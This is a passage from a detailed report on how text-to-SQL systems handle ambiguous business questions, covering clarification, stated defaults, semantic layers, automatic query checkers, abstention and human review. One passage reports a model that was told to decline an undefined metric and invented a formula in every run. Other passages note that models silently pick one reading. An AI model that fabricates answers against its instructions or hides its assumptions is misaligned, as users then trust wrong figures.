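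Unlike PlanPool in the museum task, a panel cannot adapt its questions to earlier replies. In the March example, an order's status stops mattering once the user picks the payment date, but a panel would still display the status question. The preview would show 70 under both settings, though, so the user would at least see that the choice made no difference today.

### What the questions cost the user

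Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, who don't tire of answering questions. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, instead had 14 physicians query a database of intensive-care patients with two versions of a system. One version answered immediately, while the other asked for clarification when a question was unclear, allowed follow-up questions and suggested some of its own. Across this study and two pilot studies, the system asked for clarification after 24.8% of the questions people wrote themselves, but after only 1.8% of the carefully worded questions the researchers supplied. This supports the view that benchmarks with edited questions understate how often a system needs to ask.

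The burden on the physicians seemed light. Of 42 exchanges that began with a request for clarification, 36 needed only one reply. Fifteen of the 42, the largest group, concerned which patients to include. The conversational version scored an average of 85.9 out of 100 for usability and the other 68.2, and the physicians reported no more anxiety with the conversational one. Ten of the 14 trusted its results more and none trusted them less. However, some complained that it asked too much, and two said they would still use the other version for simple questions. Lee and colleagues measured the physicians' opinions, not whether the answers matched what they meant, and the follow-up questions may explain much of the preference for the conversational version.

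**Questions that users cannot answer.** Replies in a simulation come from a person or program that has the full answer, but real users may never have thought about the point. Sullutrone and colleagues partly allow for this in ABISS by having the simulated user state no preference on anything its hidden information leaves open. A real person with no preference may still pick an option under pressure.

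The intended reading may also be missing from the options. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) tested a visual interface for choosing among readings. Its 12 participants completed 84.4% of the tasks, but seven had trouble at least once because they could not find their own reading among the options. When prompted to consider the alternatives, they settled on a different one that satisfied them. A satisfaction rating cannot show whether they found a better question or accepted the nearest substitute.

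**False certainty after a reply.** Suppose the system asks the bookkeeper whether pending orders count. The bookkeeper wants all the money that arrived in March, so they reply, "Yes, if the customer has paid." Only one of the three candidates, which totals all orders by order date, includes pending orders. The system records a "yes", discards the other two and returns 140, with no uncertainty left by its own measure. Because the bookkeeper helped choose this figure, they will find it harder to doubt.

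A truthful reply can also leave the important choice unresolved. *Asking but Missing* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve models on BIRD-Pandas, a benchmark whose answers are Python programs that use the pandas library. Each model listed its questions before writing any code. A second model, which could read the reference program, answered them in plain words, and the first model then wrote its program. Accuracy rose for all twelve, and the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, went from 72.4% to 81.7%.

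The researchers traced the remaining failures of four models and found that the largest category for every model, between 38.6% and 72.2% of its failures, came from a choice the model had never asked about. For example, a request for the districts with the most withdrawals could mean the number of withdrawals or the total amount. A model might ask how to handle ties and missing values, receive correct replies, and still rank the districts by the wrong quantity. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually asked only one or two questions and had 203 failures of this kind. Qwen3-Max asked more and had 156, although it had more failures overall.

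Giving three models a list of the kinds of choice to check raised their accuracy by 10 to 18 points over only telling them to ask questions. The list covered the data to use, business rules, the method of calculation, the form of the result, and edge cases such as missing values. The researchers derived it from models' errors against reference programs and say that it fits this benchmark rather than ambiguity in general, so a company should expect a smaller gain on its own data. The failure counts may also be too high, because BIRD-Pandas may have inherited some of BIRD's faulty reference answers. If so, some of the "missed" choices were annotators' mistakes that no sensible question would have uncovered.

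Users can get impatient if a system asks too many questions. In the ARCS comparison, allowing three questions instead of one raised accuracy by eight points, and allowing five added almost nothing more. BIRD-Interact bases its limit on the number of annotated ambiguities, which no system has in real use. PlanPool lets the agent decide how many to ask, and the agent asked nearly two more questions per task than it did without PlanPool.

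A user who is tired of questions will click the first option or say "just give me the number". The agent then has to resolve any remaining ambiguities itself. On BIRD-Lite, the free agent asked roughly two questions per task and, in 57% of tasks, never asked about at least one annotated ambiguity.

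## Answering without asking: defaults, stated assumptions and shared definitions

A system can also answer the March question without asking the bookkeeper anything:

| Approach | What the bookkeeper sees |
|---|---|
| Silent default | "Revenue in March was 90." |
| Stated default | "Revenue from completed orders placed in March was 90." |
| Several labelled answers | "All orders: 140. Completed orders: 90. Completed orders by payment date: 70." |
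| Shared definition | "Revenue in March was 70," because the shop has defined revenue as completed orders by payment date |

### When a default beats a question

The case for a silent default runs as follows:

1. A clarification question costs the user an amount *c* in time and patience, even if they meant the usual thing.
2. The default matches the user's meaning with probability *p*.
3. When it doesn't match, the wrong answer costs *L*.
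4. Asking removes the risk of a wrong answer.
5. So the system should ask only when the expected loss from guessing is larger than the cost of asking:

$$(1-p) \times L > c.$$

Suppose answering a clarifying question takes the user one minute and a wrong figure wastes 20. The system should then ask unless *p*, the probability that the user means the default, is above 0.95. If 97 of 100 users mean the default, guessing wastes 60 minutes, while asking takes 100. If only 90 do, guessing wastes 200 minutes. The case for using the default is even stronger for the details that Gomm and colleagues describe, which people deliberately leave for the system to settle.

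The arithmetic is sound, but a company rarely knows *p*. The model's own probability is no substitute, and conventions vary between groups of people. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) examined benchmark questions that ask for the highest or lowest item without mentioning ties. BIRD's and Spider's own annotators returned a single row in over 90% of these cases, while annotators of two older question sets that Spider imported did so in only 21 of 247. A default learned from one group would often be wrong for the other.

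The errors may also be concentrated in one group, which an average doesn't show. If the three people in 100 who mean something else are the shop's bookkeepers, *p* is 0.97 for the company as a whole but zero for them. A separate default for each role would help, provided the system knows who is asking.

The loss *L* is even harder to estimate, because it falls on someone who doesn't see the error. Users complain about unnecessary questions but not about wrong figures that look right, so a company that adjusts its system in response to complaints will tend to guess too often. The size of the error also varies widely. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a certain kind of transaction, and the answer is 55 if each account is counted once but 2,260 if every matching row is counted.

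Asking the user doesn't entirely remove the risk of misreading a question. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered AMBROSIA's questions in conversation with a simulated user. Without guidance, the model made 0.89 wrong assumptions per conversation. Telling it to ask about any ambiguity it detected reduced that to 0.34, but conversations grew from 1.84 to 3.33 turns and accuracy fell from 66.2% to 61.7%. The model asked roughly one repeated question and more than one irrelevant question per conversation.

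This seems to support defaults when users correct mistakes, as the simulated user did by rejecting every wrong assumption and supplying the intended meaning. A wrong guess therefore only added a turn. The bookkeeper who receives 90 has no reason to send a correction, so the experiment is weak evidence about silent defaults in real use.

### Stating the reading

A stated default gives the user a chance to catch the mistake. If a share *d* of the users who get the wrong reading notice it, and correcting it costs almost nothing, the system should ask when

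$$(1-p)(1-d) \times L > c.$$

With the same penalties as before, the threshold for *p* falls from 0.95 to 0.90 if half of these users notice, and to 0.50 if nine in ten do. Stating the assumption could therefore replace many clarifying questions, but only if users read it and understand what it rules out.

Some products already tell users how they interpreted a question. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst does so with the words "We interpreted your question as...". To see what models do without this feature, the researchers built 204 sets of three requests on real benchmark databases. In each set, two requests specify different options for one choice in a calculation, and the third leaves that choice open.

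One open request was for the "average rental price per day" of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging the daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. All four models tested returned the average of daily prices. Two of the responses mentioned there was a choice, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave the other result.

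The prompt told the models to state any important assumption and to supply SQL for other readings, but they named the choice in only 38% to 70% of the sets. In the sets where a model could compute both readings when asked for each, it returned both 15% to 58% of the time. When a model stated its reading, the statement matched its SQL in 99% to 100% of cases.

These results support trusting a model's stated reading of a question as a description of the figure it returns, but they don't support assuming the question was clear when the model states no reading. Even an accurate description can leave out other possible readings, as a data-analysis agent's report can.

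### Returning several answers

Saparina and Lapata define a complete answer to an ambiguous request as a set of pairs, each containing a reading and its result. They expect at most five pairs and suggest that clarification may work better when there are more. A business question with three independent two-way choices has eight readings, which exceeds that limit.

Xu and colleagues propose a method called Decide-then-answer. One model call lists up to four readings of a request. The system answers each in a separate call, runs the queries, and shows identical results only once. The first answer appears as the main one, with the others as alternatives.

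With this method, on 111 of the open requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings for 78 and GPT-6 Sol for 62. On 90 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions, Sonnet returned every reading for 32 and Sol for 37. A single-answer system returned every reading for only 9 and 8 of these questions, respectively, and could not return both readings for any open request because it writes only one query. The method was about as precise as the single answer on clear requests, so the extra coverage did not come from adding alternatives to every request. But it still missed at least one reading for most of the AMBROSIA questions.

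The researchers also simulated a second turn. Per 100 requests, the method needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns than a system that asked for clarification, and 15 to 22 fewer than one that gave a single answer. But the simulated user always recognised the intended reading and always objected when it was missing. Counting turns also leaves out the effort of comparing the answers.

A user who picks the right reading of a question can still get a wrong result, because many systems then rewrite the question to include that choice and can drop a formula, a column or a join. In 363 tests, leaving the question unchanged and adding one sentence about the choice gave the right result 80.7% of the time. Two kinds of rewriting scored 8.5 and 10.5 percentage points lower.

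*ODIN* (2025), a system for databases with confusing schemas, offers the user several SQL queries and saves their choice for future questions. If the user selects the query that takes "hometown" from the `origin` column instead of `birthplace`, it uses `origin` for that word from then on. This gives each user a personal default, but an accidental choice becomes a default too, and users have to be able to tell the queries apart.

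### Do people notice, and do they choose correctly?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether business users are more likely to end up with the figure they need when they see a single figure, a figure with its assumption, or several labelled figures. Xu and colleagues leave how analysts act on a reported choice to future work. The share *d* is therefore unknown.

The closest evidence comes from *PleaSQLarify*, the visual interface whose users sometimes could not find the reading they intended. Four of its 12 participants said they had not recognised the ambiguity until they saw the alternatives. One realised that films "lasting two hours" could mean either exactly two hours or longer. Five found a query they considered more useful than the one they first intended. This suggests that showing alternatives can reveal choices people had overlooked. But the participants all knew some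 SQL, the researchers had asked them to explore the alternatives, and there was no comparison group that saw only one answer.

In the preliminary study for *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), participants wanted to check the AI's assumptions but had to look for them in its code, and they wrote 36 prompts to correct wrong ones. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) tested people who were helping a tool select the right program from several candidates. They answered multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately than questions that required them to supply the program's output for a given input. Choosing from labelled options may therefore be easier than checking a result from scratch, although the study did not involve databases and its participants knew they had a choice to make.

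### Fixing meanings in advance

A company can also define its terms before anyone asks a question. The software industry calls a collection of such definitions a *semantic layer*. Dave and colleagues describe it as a formal mapping between business concepts and database tables that limits which joins and filters a query may use.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, distinguish two forms. In one, the company gives the model a document of definitions, and the model still writes the SQL and may ignore them. In the other, the company stores each metric as code. A simplified entry for the shop might be:

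```yaml
metric: revenue
table: orders
calculation: SUM(amount)
filter: status = 'completed'
date: paid_date
```

The model now only has to turn "What was revenue in March?" into a metric, `revenue`, and a period, March 2026. A program called a compiler combines these with the stored entry and writes the query, which returns 70. The same metric and period always produce the same query. The model cannot include pending orders or count order 101 twice, because it writes neither the filter nor the joins.

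### How much do definitions help?

Companies that sell semantic layers ran much of the available testing. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for one of them, Cube. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, report a test by their employer, dbt Labs, which also sells a semantic layer. Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, tested a system he designed at Cox Automotive. The best-known academic figures come from BIRD, whose creators compared results with and without a sentence of background knowledge for each question.

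| Test | Form of the definitions | Right without them | Right with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, GPT-4 | One sentence per question | 34.9% | 54.9% |
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 99 retail questions, three models | 4-kilobyte document | 45.5–50.5% | 67.7–68.7% |
| Pillai, 40 questions on US vehicle-safety data | Definitions in the prompt | 65% | 68% |
| Ganz and Perigaud, 11 insurance questions, 20 runs each, two models | Stored metrics and a compiler | 84.1–90.0% | 98.2–100% |

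BIRD's background sentences raised the scores of human experts by about as much, from 72.4% to 93.0%. This is strong evidence that the experts had lacked information, not skill at SQL. Rumiantsau and Fokeev found the same pattern among models, where the document made a much larger difference than the choice of model. In their database, for example, "sales" means online sales by convention, which isn't recorded in the schema. They deliberately included questions that depend on such conventions, and about a third of the answers were still wrong with the document.

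Pillai's small gain understates the value of the definitions. They eliminated missing filters, which had affected 73% of the queries. But a third of the queries still included data that the user had no permission to see, because the system had not received the access rules. Once the system also had those rules, other reporting conventions and automatic checks on each query, it answered all 40 questions correctly. On synthetic car-dealer data, definitions alone raised accuracy from 0% to 50%. Without them, the model could not determine that "service revenue" included only closed orders from retail customers.

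dbt's near-perfect scores depend on preparation. On the original tables, the layer answered 72.7% of questions correctly, compared with 64.5% for free SQL. According to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, three of the 11 questions needed joins that the layer could not express, and it failed on all of them. The testers then had a language model create three extra tables to cover these 11 questions, which produced the scores in the table above. The extra tables also raised free SQL from 64.5% to between 84.1% and 90.0%. Better-organised data therefore accounted for 20 to 25 points of improvement in free SQL, and the layer added another 8 to 16.

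The vendors' strongest argument is that a question outside the layer's scope typically produces an error message, while free SQL may return a plausible wrong number. This helps users who can't read the query, but only if the system doesn't fall back to free SQL without telling them.

### What definitions leave open

Stored definitions settle only the choices that their authors foresaw. If the shop stores both `revenue` and `order_value`, a request for "March sales" could refer to either, and the compiler will write a correct query for whichever metric the model selects. Ganz and Perigaud write that the layer never silently returns wrong data, but by their own explanation, the query is guaranteed to be correct only if the model picks the right metric and grouping.

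People also ask about terms that nobody has defined. In Pillai's hardest test, Claude Opus 4.8 received a question about "year-over-year change", which was not among the approved metrics. The model was instructed to decline such requests but invented a formula in all three runs. The automatic checks blocked queries with missing filters or forbidden data every time, but recognising an undefined term still depended on the model's judgement.

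Shared definitions also leave some details of individual requests open. Three of Pillai's questions omitted the year, and the system used the current year to date while the answer key assumed 2025. Xu and colleagues make the same point about ties and about which rows a ratio includes. A definition of revenue doesn't settle whether a request for the customer with the highest revenue should return one customer or everyone tied for first.

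Two departments may also have stored different definitions of the same word, which Sullutrone and colleagues count as a separate form of ambiguity. It is then up to the department heads to agree on one definition. Until they do, separate names such as "booked revenue" and "cash revenue" at least make the difference visible.

### Giving columns clearer names

Some ambiguity comes from the names in the database, and a company can remove it without changing the data. A *view* is a stored query that behaves like a table, so it can present a column called `salary` as `annual_salary_usd`. *Schema-Refiner*, an anonymous paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, describes a system that automates this. The system groups related columns, and a language model uses each group and some sample values to suggest clear names. One program then creates the views, and another translates queries on them into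 queries on the original tables.

To test the system, the researchers gave Spider's databases confusing names and checked the changes by hand. They then measured the accuracy of three text-to-SQL systems on the development questions:

| System | Original names | Confusing names | Names from Schema-Refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL | 82.6% | 58.2% | 76.4% |
| DAIL-SQL | 83.0% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
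| MAC-SQL | 85.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Two systems recovered about three quarters of their loss, while MAC-SQL, which had lost much less, barely improved. The test may overstate the method's benefit, because GPT-4.1 both introduced the confusing names and suggested the replacements. Every confusing column also had a clear original name to recover, which is not always true in an old company database.

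A generated column name can be a misreading of the data. One column contained Bristol, Bath, Wasps and Sale, a mixture of cities and sports teams. The system named it `employee_team_name`, but it held employees' cities, so questions about where employees were based failed. A clear but wrong name is worse than a confusing one because it looks like documentation, which gives even a careful analyst less reason to check it. Someone who knows the data should therefore approve each new name.

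Renaming the columns would not help with the March question, because `order_date` and `paid_date` are already clear. The shop could instead give the model a view of only completed payments by month, with a column called `revenue`. The bookkeeper and the sales manager would then both get 70, and the model would no longer have the data to return 140.

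## Automatic checks on a finished answer

Clear column names and stored definitions do not prevent every mistake. A model that writes its own SQL can still join `order_items` needlessly and count order 101 twice. Some systems therefore add a last step, in which a program examines the finished query and decides whether the user should see the result. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, treat this step, called verification, as a task of its own. A checker $V$ receives the question $q$, the query $s$ and the schema $d$, and returns a verdict:

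$$V(q, s, d) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}.$$

The checker has no reference query to compare against, because nobody has written one for a question a user has just typed. The database's error messages are little help. In *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), all but nine of 667 wrong queries that one system wrote for BIRD questions were valid SQL.

A checker can let a wrong query through or refuse a right one, so it needs two error rates:

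$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong queries accepted}}{\text{all wrong queries}}, \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{right queries refused}}{\text{all right queries}}.$$

A checker can bring its rate of accepting wrong queries down to zero by rejecting everything, or its rate of rejecting correct queries down to zero by accepting everything.

### Three ways to check a query

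Alrashed and colleagues at Google compared three checkers, all built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each uses fresh model calls with no access to how the generator arrived at its query.

In a *direct critique*, the model reads the question, the schema and the SQL, and labels the query correct or incorrect. Many text-to-SQL systems do this.

A *round-trip critique* translates the SQL back into a question. One model call receives only the SQL and the schema, and writes the question that the query seems to answer. A second call scores how well this matches the user's question, from 1 to 5, and the checker rejects the query if the score is below 4. For the March query with the needless join, the first call might write "What is the total amount of completed March orders, counted once per product?" The phrase "counted once per product" should lead the second call to give a low score.

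*Synthetic execution* tests the query on invented data. The model invents a tiny database and the correct answer to the question on that database, in either order. The checker then runs the SQL and accepts the query only if the result matches the predicted answer. If the invented data include an order of 60 with two products, the query with the needless join returns 120 instead of 60, and the checker rejects it.

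To measure the error rates, the researchers had a strong system write a query for each question in the Spider and KaggleDBQA test sets and the BIRD development set. They labelled the queries by execution accuracy.

| Checker | False acceptance | False rejection | Model calls | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 0.775 | 0.062 | 1 | 8 |
| Round-trip critique | 0.658 | 0.158 | 2 | 41 |
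| Synthetic execution | 0.595 | 0.169 | 2 | 51 |
| Round trip and synthetic execution must both accept | 0.402 | 0.305 | 4 | over 90 |
| All three must accept | 0.364 | 0.326 | 5 | about 100 |
| Any one of the three may accept | 0.914 | 0.012 | 5 | about 100 |

The common method, direct critique, let through more than three quarters of the wrong queries. Requiring all three checkers to accept a query caught 64% of the wrong ones, but also rejected a third of the correct ones and took longer than many users would wait.

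Combining checkers helps most when they make different mistakes. If two checkers' errors were unrelated, the share of wrong queries that both accept would be the product of the rates at which each accepts them. For the round trip and synthetic execution, the product is 0.39 and the measured share was 0.40. For the round trip and the direct critique, the product is 0.51 but the measured share was 0.60, probably because both checkers compare texts and so miss many of the same errors. Running the query is therefore the more useful check to add to the round trip.

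### What one checker does to 1,000 answers

On BIRD, 41.3% of the generated queries were wrong by the benchmark's labels. Synthetic execution had a false acceptance rate of 0.567 there and a false rejection rate of 0.286. Applied to 1,000 answers, these rates give:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 587 | 413 | 1,000 |
| Delivered to the user | 419 | 234 | 653 |
| Refused | 168 | 179 | 347 |

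With the checker, 36% of the 653 delivered answers were wrong, compared with 41% without it. Nearly half of the answers it refused were right. Users who know that a checker approved every figure may trust the figures more than this small improvement justifies.

These numbers are approximate because the labels come from execution accuracy. The false rejection rate also includes the benchmark's own reference queries, which the researchers gave to the checker along with the generated ones. Some of those reference queries are wrong, so rejecting them is correct. Some of the generated queries marked wrong also fit another reading of the question. Xu and colleagues looked at 79 BIRD questions for which two valid readings gave different answers. Accepting either reading raised the accuracy of four models from 25% to 57%.

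### Auditing the queries that the checker refused

Synthetic execution rejected 1,067 reference queries across the three benchmarks. Alrashed and colleagues sorted these into six groups, by benchmark and by whether the checker had also rejected the generated query for the same question. They judged 15 randomly chosen queries from each group by hand.

| What the checker refused | Reference queries | Faulty in the sample | Estimated faulty |
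|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reference query | 358 | 43 of 45 | 345 |
| Both queries | 709 | 20 of 45 | 329 |
| **Total** | **1,067** | **63 of 90** | **674** |

The 99% confidence interval for the total is wide, from 359 to 910, because the samples are small and the researchers added up the limits for the six groups. The first row is more useful. When a checker rejects the reference query but accepts a different one, the reference is almost certainly wrong, so a benchmark's maintainers could review those cases first.

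Some of the faults are obvious. For a question about acres burned in North Carolina, the reference query filtered on "NY" instead of "NC". Other faults don't change the answer on the benchmark's data. The reference query for the number of cities in Orange County, Virginia, counts rows, which happens to give the right answer. The same query for Loudoun County would return 36 instead of 16, because cities there appear in more than one row. The checker also made mistakes. In one invented database, missing heights appeared as −1, which distorted the query's average height for a group of superheroes.

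After allowing for the faulty references, the researchers estimate that synthetic execution rejects about 4% of correct queries, instead of 17%, and accepts about 41% of wrong ones, instead of 60%. The correction is reasonable for plain errors, but the audit also counts ambiguous questions as benchmark faults, and these made up 21% of the sampled cases. One question asks for the "most popular" state in commodities distribution, which could mean the most records or the largest volume. When the checker rejected a query for one of these readings, the correction treated the rejection as justified, although a user could have meant that reading. The corrected rates are therefore too favourable on the questions where silent misreadings occur.

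### Which errors do models notice?

The benchmark by Liu, Shen and colleagues contains 1,019 right and 999 wrong queries for BIRD questions, with the faults in the wrong ones sorted into 31 types. Six models from 2024 judged 75.2% of the queries correctly on average, where guessing would give about half. GPT-4o caught 85% of the wrong queries but rejected 31% of the right ones. In contrast, the direct critique in the Google study accepted most wrong queries and rejected few right ones. Either the different instructions or the different wrong queries could explain the contrast, so a published error rate is weak evidence of how the same method will do at another company.

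When the models had to name the fault, they most often identified a wrong sort direction (58% to 83% of cases) and a condition stated in the question but missing from the SQL (36% to 71%). None of the six ever identified a wrong join type. They identified a wrong choice about counting duplicates in at most 7% of cases and a missing condition that the question only implied in at most 14%. Naming a fault is harder than noticing that something is wrong, but these results are discouraging because two readings of a business question often differ in their joins, their handling of duplicates or their unstated conditions.

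Newer models do better on some data. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) examined a checker already in use on a table of telecom customers. They measured its agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On 234 queries, most of which the checker had flagged, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.04 and had rejected 77% of the queries that people judged correct.

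Most of those refusals occurred because the checker treated income grades outside A to D as invalid. It was given the first rows of each result, and when these included customers with a grade of "E" or "z", it refused the query, though the question had not excluded any grades. Hiding the results cut its wrong refusals from 77% to 7%, but raised the share of bad queries it accepted from 14% to 60%.

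Replacing the model worked better. Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.94 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.93 on 200 queries drawn at random, and they scored 0.72 and 0.71 on the harder set. The researchers also tried three strong models together, accepting or refusing a query only when all three agreed and sending the rest to a person. The three models agreed on 89.7% of the harder set, and the agreement between their shared verdicts and people's was 0.79. Adding the weak model to a stronger one made the results worse, because the weak one was wrong in 142 of the 154 cases where the two disagreed.

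These results are good, but the case was easy. The database is a single table, so no query can contain a wrong join, and earlier steps had discarded questions on which several models disagreed. Few of the remaining questions therefore had competing readings.

Results on varied databases are weaker. *TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) trained a small checker on 67 signals, such as whether the question seems ambiguous and whether the query removes duplicates. The checker correctly judged 62.5% of 1,521 generated queries on BIRD databases it had not seen, against 57.5% for an earlier trained checker. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) found that trained checkers rank right queries above wrong ones 77% to 80% of the time on familiar databases but only about 66% on new ones. A company could train a useful checker for its own data, but only if people first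 label enough of its queries.

### Refusing to answer

A system with a checker can use *abstention*, which means declining to answer when confidence is too low. Execution accuracy gives a refusal the same score as a wrong answer, namely zero, so it rewards guessing. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, proposed a score that treats the two differently:

$$\phi_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a right answer, or for refusing an unanswerable question} \\ 0 & \text{for refusing an answerable question} \\ -c & \text{for a wrong answer, or for answering an unanswerable question.} \end{cases}$$

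The penalty $c$ is the number of right answers needed to offset one wrong one, and a system's score is the average over all questions. With $c = 10$, a system needs more than ten right answers for every wrong one to score above zero on answerable questions.

Half of the questions in *TrustSQL* are unanswerable, so a system that refuses everything scores 50% whatever the penalty. With a penalty of $c = 10$, the best method beat that score on only two of the four datasets, with 51.4% on one and 50.1% on the other. The method that scored 50.1% wrote one correct query and refused every other question. The models were GPT-3.5 and others of its time, and current ones would score higher, but comparing a system with one that refuses everything is still a good test.

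Applied to the 1,000 BIRD answers, and assuming that every question is answerable, the score gives:

| Penalty $c$ | No checker | With synthetic execution | Refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.587 | 0.419 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.174 | 0.185 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.239 | −0.049 | 0 |
| 10 | −3.543 | −1.921 | 0 |

The checker is worth using if a wrong answer does at least about as much harm as a right answer does good. But if a wrong answer does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the company would do better to switch the system off for these questions than to rely on the checker. A stricter combination of checkers raises this limit, but the system then refuses more questions. Across all three benchmarks, requiring all three checkers to accept an answer raised the share of right answers from 73% to 83%, and the system then answered 59% of the questions.

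A system could instead refuse to answer when its own confidence is low. Richardson tested this with GPT-4o-mini, which reviewed each of its queries, corrected it if necessary and stated how sure it was. It reported at least 90% confidence for 99% of the queries, but fewer than half were right. Agreement among several sampled queries was a better guide, and separate models acting as judges were better still. Combining judges from two companies worked best. With a target of at most 30% wrong answers, this combination let the system answer 27% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong.

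Some methods use labelled examples to choose a confidence threshold meant to keep the chance of returning a wrong answer below a set limit, such as 10%, on similar questions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*. Their system sampled 50 queries per question, grouped those with the same result, and answered only if the largest group was large enough. They set the limit at 10%, measured by execution accuracy on the benchmark's database. Two SQL experts then judged the answers without seeing the benchmark's labels, and found a risk of 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another. The mathematics was sound, but the guarantee covered only agreement with the benchmark's labels, which were often wrong.

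Even perfect labels would not protect the bookkeeper, because agreement among sampled queries shows only the model's usual reading.

### Can a checker catch a misreading?

Most of the errors discussed so far are ones that a careful stranger could find. There is a simple argument that checkers cannot do the same for silent misreadings:

1. A checker receives the question, the schema and the query, but no information about what the asker meant.
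2. It therefore has to judge the query against its own reading of the question.
3. Language models tend to choose the same reading of an ambiguous question.
4. So when a generator misreads a question, the checker will usually accept the query.
5. So the checker's acceptance is no evidence that the asker meant that reading.

The first premise is true of every checker described above, but only because of the inputs their designers chose. A checker could also receive the company's definitions, the asker's role or the earlier conversation.

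The second premise covers two kinds of checker. A lenient one accepts any reasonable reading, so it approves 140, 90 and 70 alike. A strict one accepts only the reading it rates most natural. Suppose that reading is completed orders by order date, which gives 90, and the generator returns the 70 that the bookkeeper wants. The strict checker rejects it, and if the system retries until a query passes, the bookkeeper gets 90. Strictness thus makes less common readings harder to obtain.

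For the third premise, the most direct evidence comes from ABISS, where 94% of the models that had a preferred reading preferred the same one. Research on other tasks points the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models are, the more their mistakes coincide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses, and the correlation $\rho$ between their errors was 0.56. The number of independent judges that $n$ correlated judges are worth is

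$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4.$$

Other results count against the third premise. Richardson's judges from two companies made fairly different errors, and the Claude and Codex agents disagreed about whether trading volume means dollars or shares. So the premise holds only as a tendency, and a second model will sometimes disagree with the first because it reads the question differently.

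The conclusion doesn't need the third premise, however. Let $I$ be the reading the asker intends and $A$ the event that the checker accepts. If the checker sees only the question, the schema and the query, then for a given question and query its verdict is equally likely whatever this asker had in mind, so $P(A \mid I) = P(A)$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid I)\,P(I)}{P(A)} = P(I).$$

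Suppose 80% of the people who ask the shop's March question mean completed orders by order date. If a checker accepts the query for that meaning, which returns 90, the chance that this asker meant it is still 80%, and the same is true if ten checkers accept it. A newcomer could learn from their agreement how people commonly use the word "revenue", since models learn from common usage, but not whether the person asking is the bookkeeper.

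A checker's acceptance is still evidence against plain errors. If a good checker accepts the answer, the figure is less likely to be 150, but acceptance doesn't help decide between 140, 90 and 70.

### Checks that can still help

A flagged query can be more informative than an accepted one, because the flag may reveal a second reading of the question. Liu, Wu and Fang ran four checkers on 106 reference queries from BIRD's financial database, and the checkers flagged 65. The researchers judged that 27 of these were wrong, 22 were right, and 16 belonged to questions with several defensible queries. A system that silently discards a flagged query, or replaces it with one that passes, loses any sign of a second reading. It could show the user the results of both queries instead.

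A designer can also make disagreement more likely by instructing the second model to look for a different reading instead of grading the first, as Yin and colleagues do in AIR. In the study by Xu and colleagues, models that left out one of two readings could compute the missing one in 72% to 94% of cases when asked for it directly. Synthetic execution could also make disagreement more likely if the invented data included a pending order and a late payment, so that the readings gave different totals. Alrashed and colleagues suggest using such conflicts to explain to users why a question is unclear.

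Other checks supply the information that the first premise rules out. If the shop has defined revenue as completed orders by payment date, an ordinary program can test whether the query filters on `paid_date` and `status` without having to interpret "revenue". In Pillai's tests, such automatic rules blocked every query with a missing filter. They cover only terms that somebody has defined, and they apply the company's definition even when the asker means something else.

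The round-trip critique already produces a sentence that the asker could judge. Its first step describes the query without access to the question, so it cannot repeat the word "revenue" unless the SQL contains it. For the query that returns 90, it might write "What is the total amount of completed orders placed in March 2026?" The checker passes this sentence to another model, which rates it close enough to the original question. The bookkeeper, who wanted payments, could see from the word "placed" that 90 is the wrong figure.

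## How users and overseers catch wrong numbers

The bookkeeper knows that they want the money that arrived in March, information that the checkers described so far do not receive. That should make them the best person to catch the wrong 90. But they have to look past the figure, understand how the system got it, and doubt an answer that looks finished. Researchers have observed that people do this unreliably, both with generated SQL and with whole analyses written by AI.

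### People who can read the query

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, compared a commercial text-to-SQL product with writing SQL by hand. They hired 20 freelance analysts and graduate students who knew SQL and assigned ten at random to each method. Both groups worked on the same 12 BIRD tasks. The product used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and let people read and edit its SQL before running it.

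| | With the product | SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 418 seconds | 629 seconds |
| Right answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Wrong, but the result looked normal | 34 | 26 |
| Wrong, with an error, an empty result or no answer | 27 | 15 |
| Wrong, type unclear | 4 | 2 |
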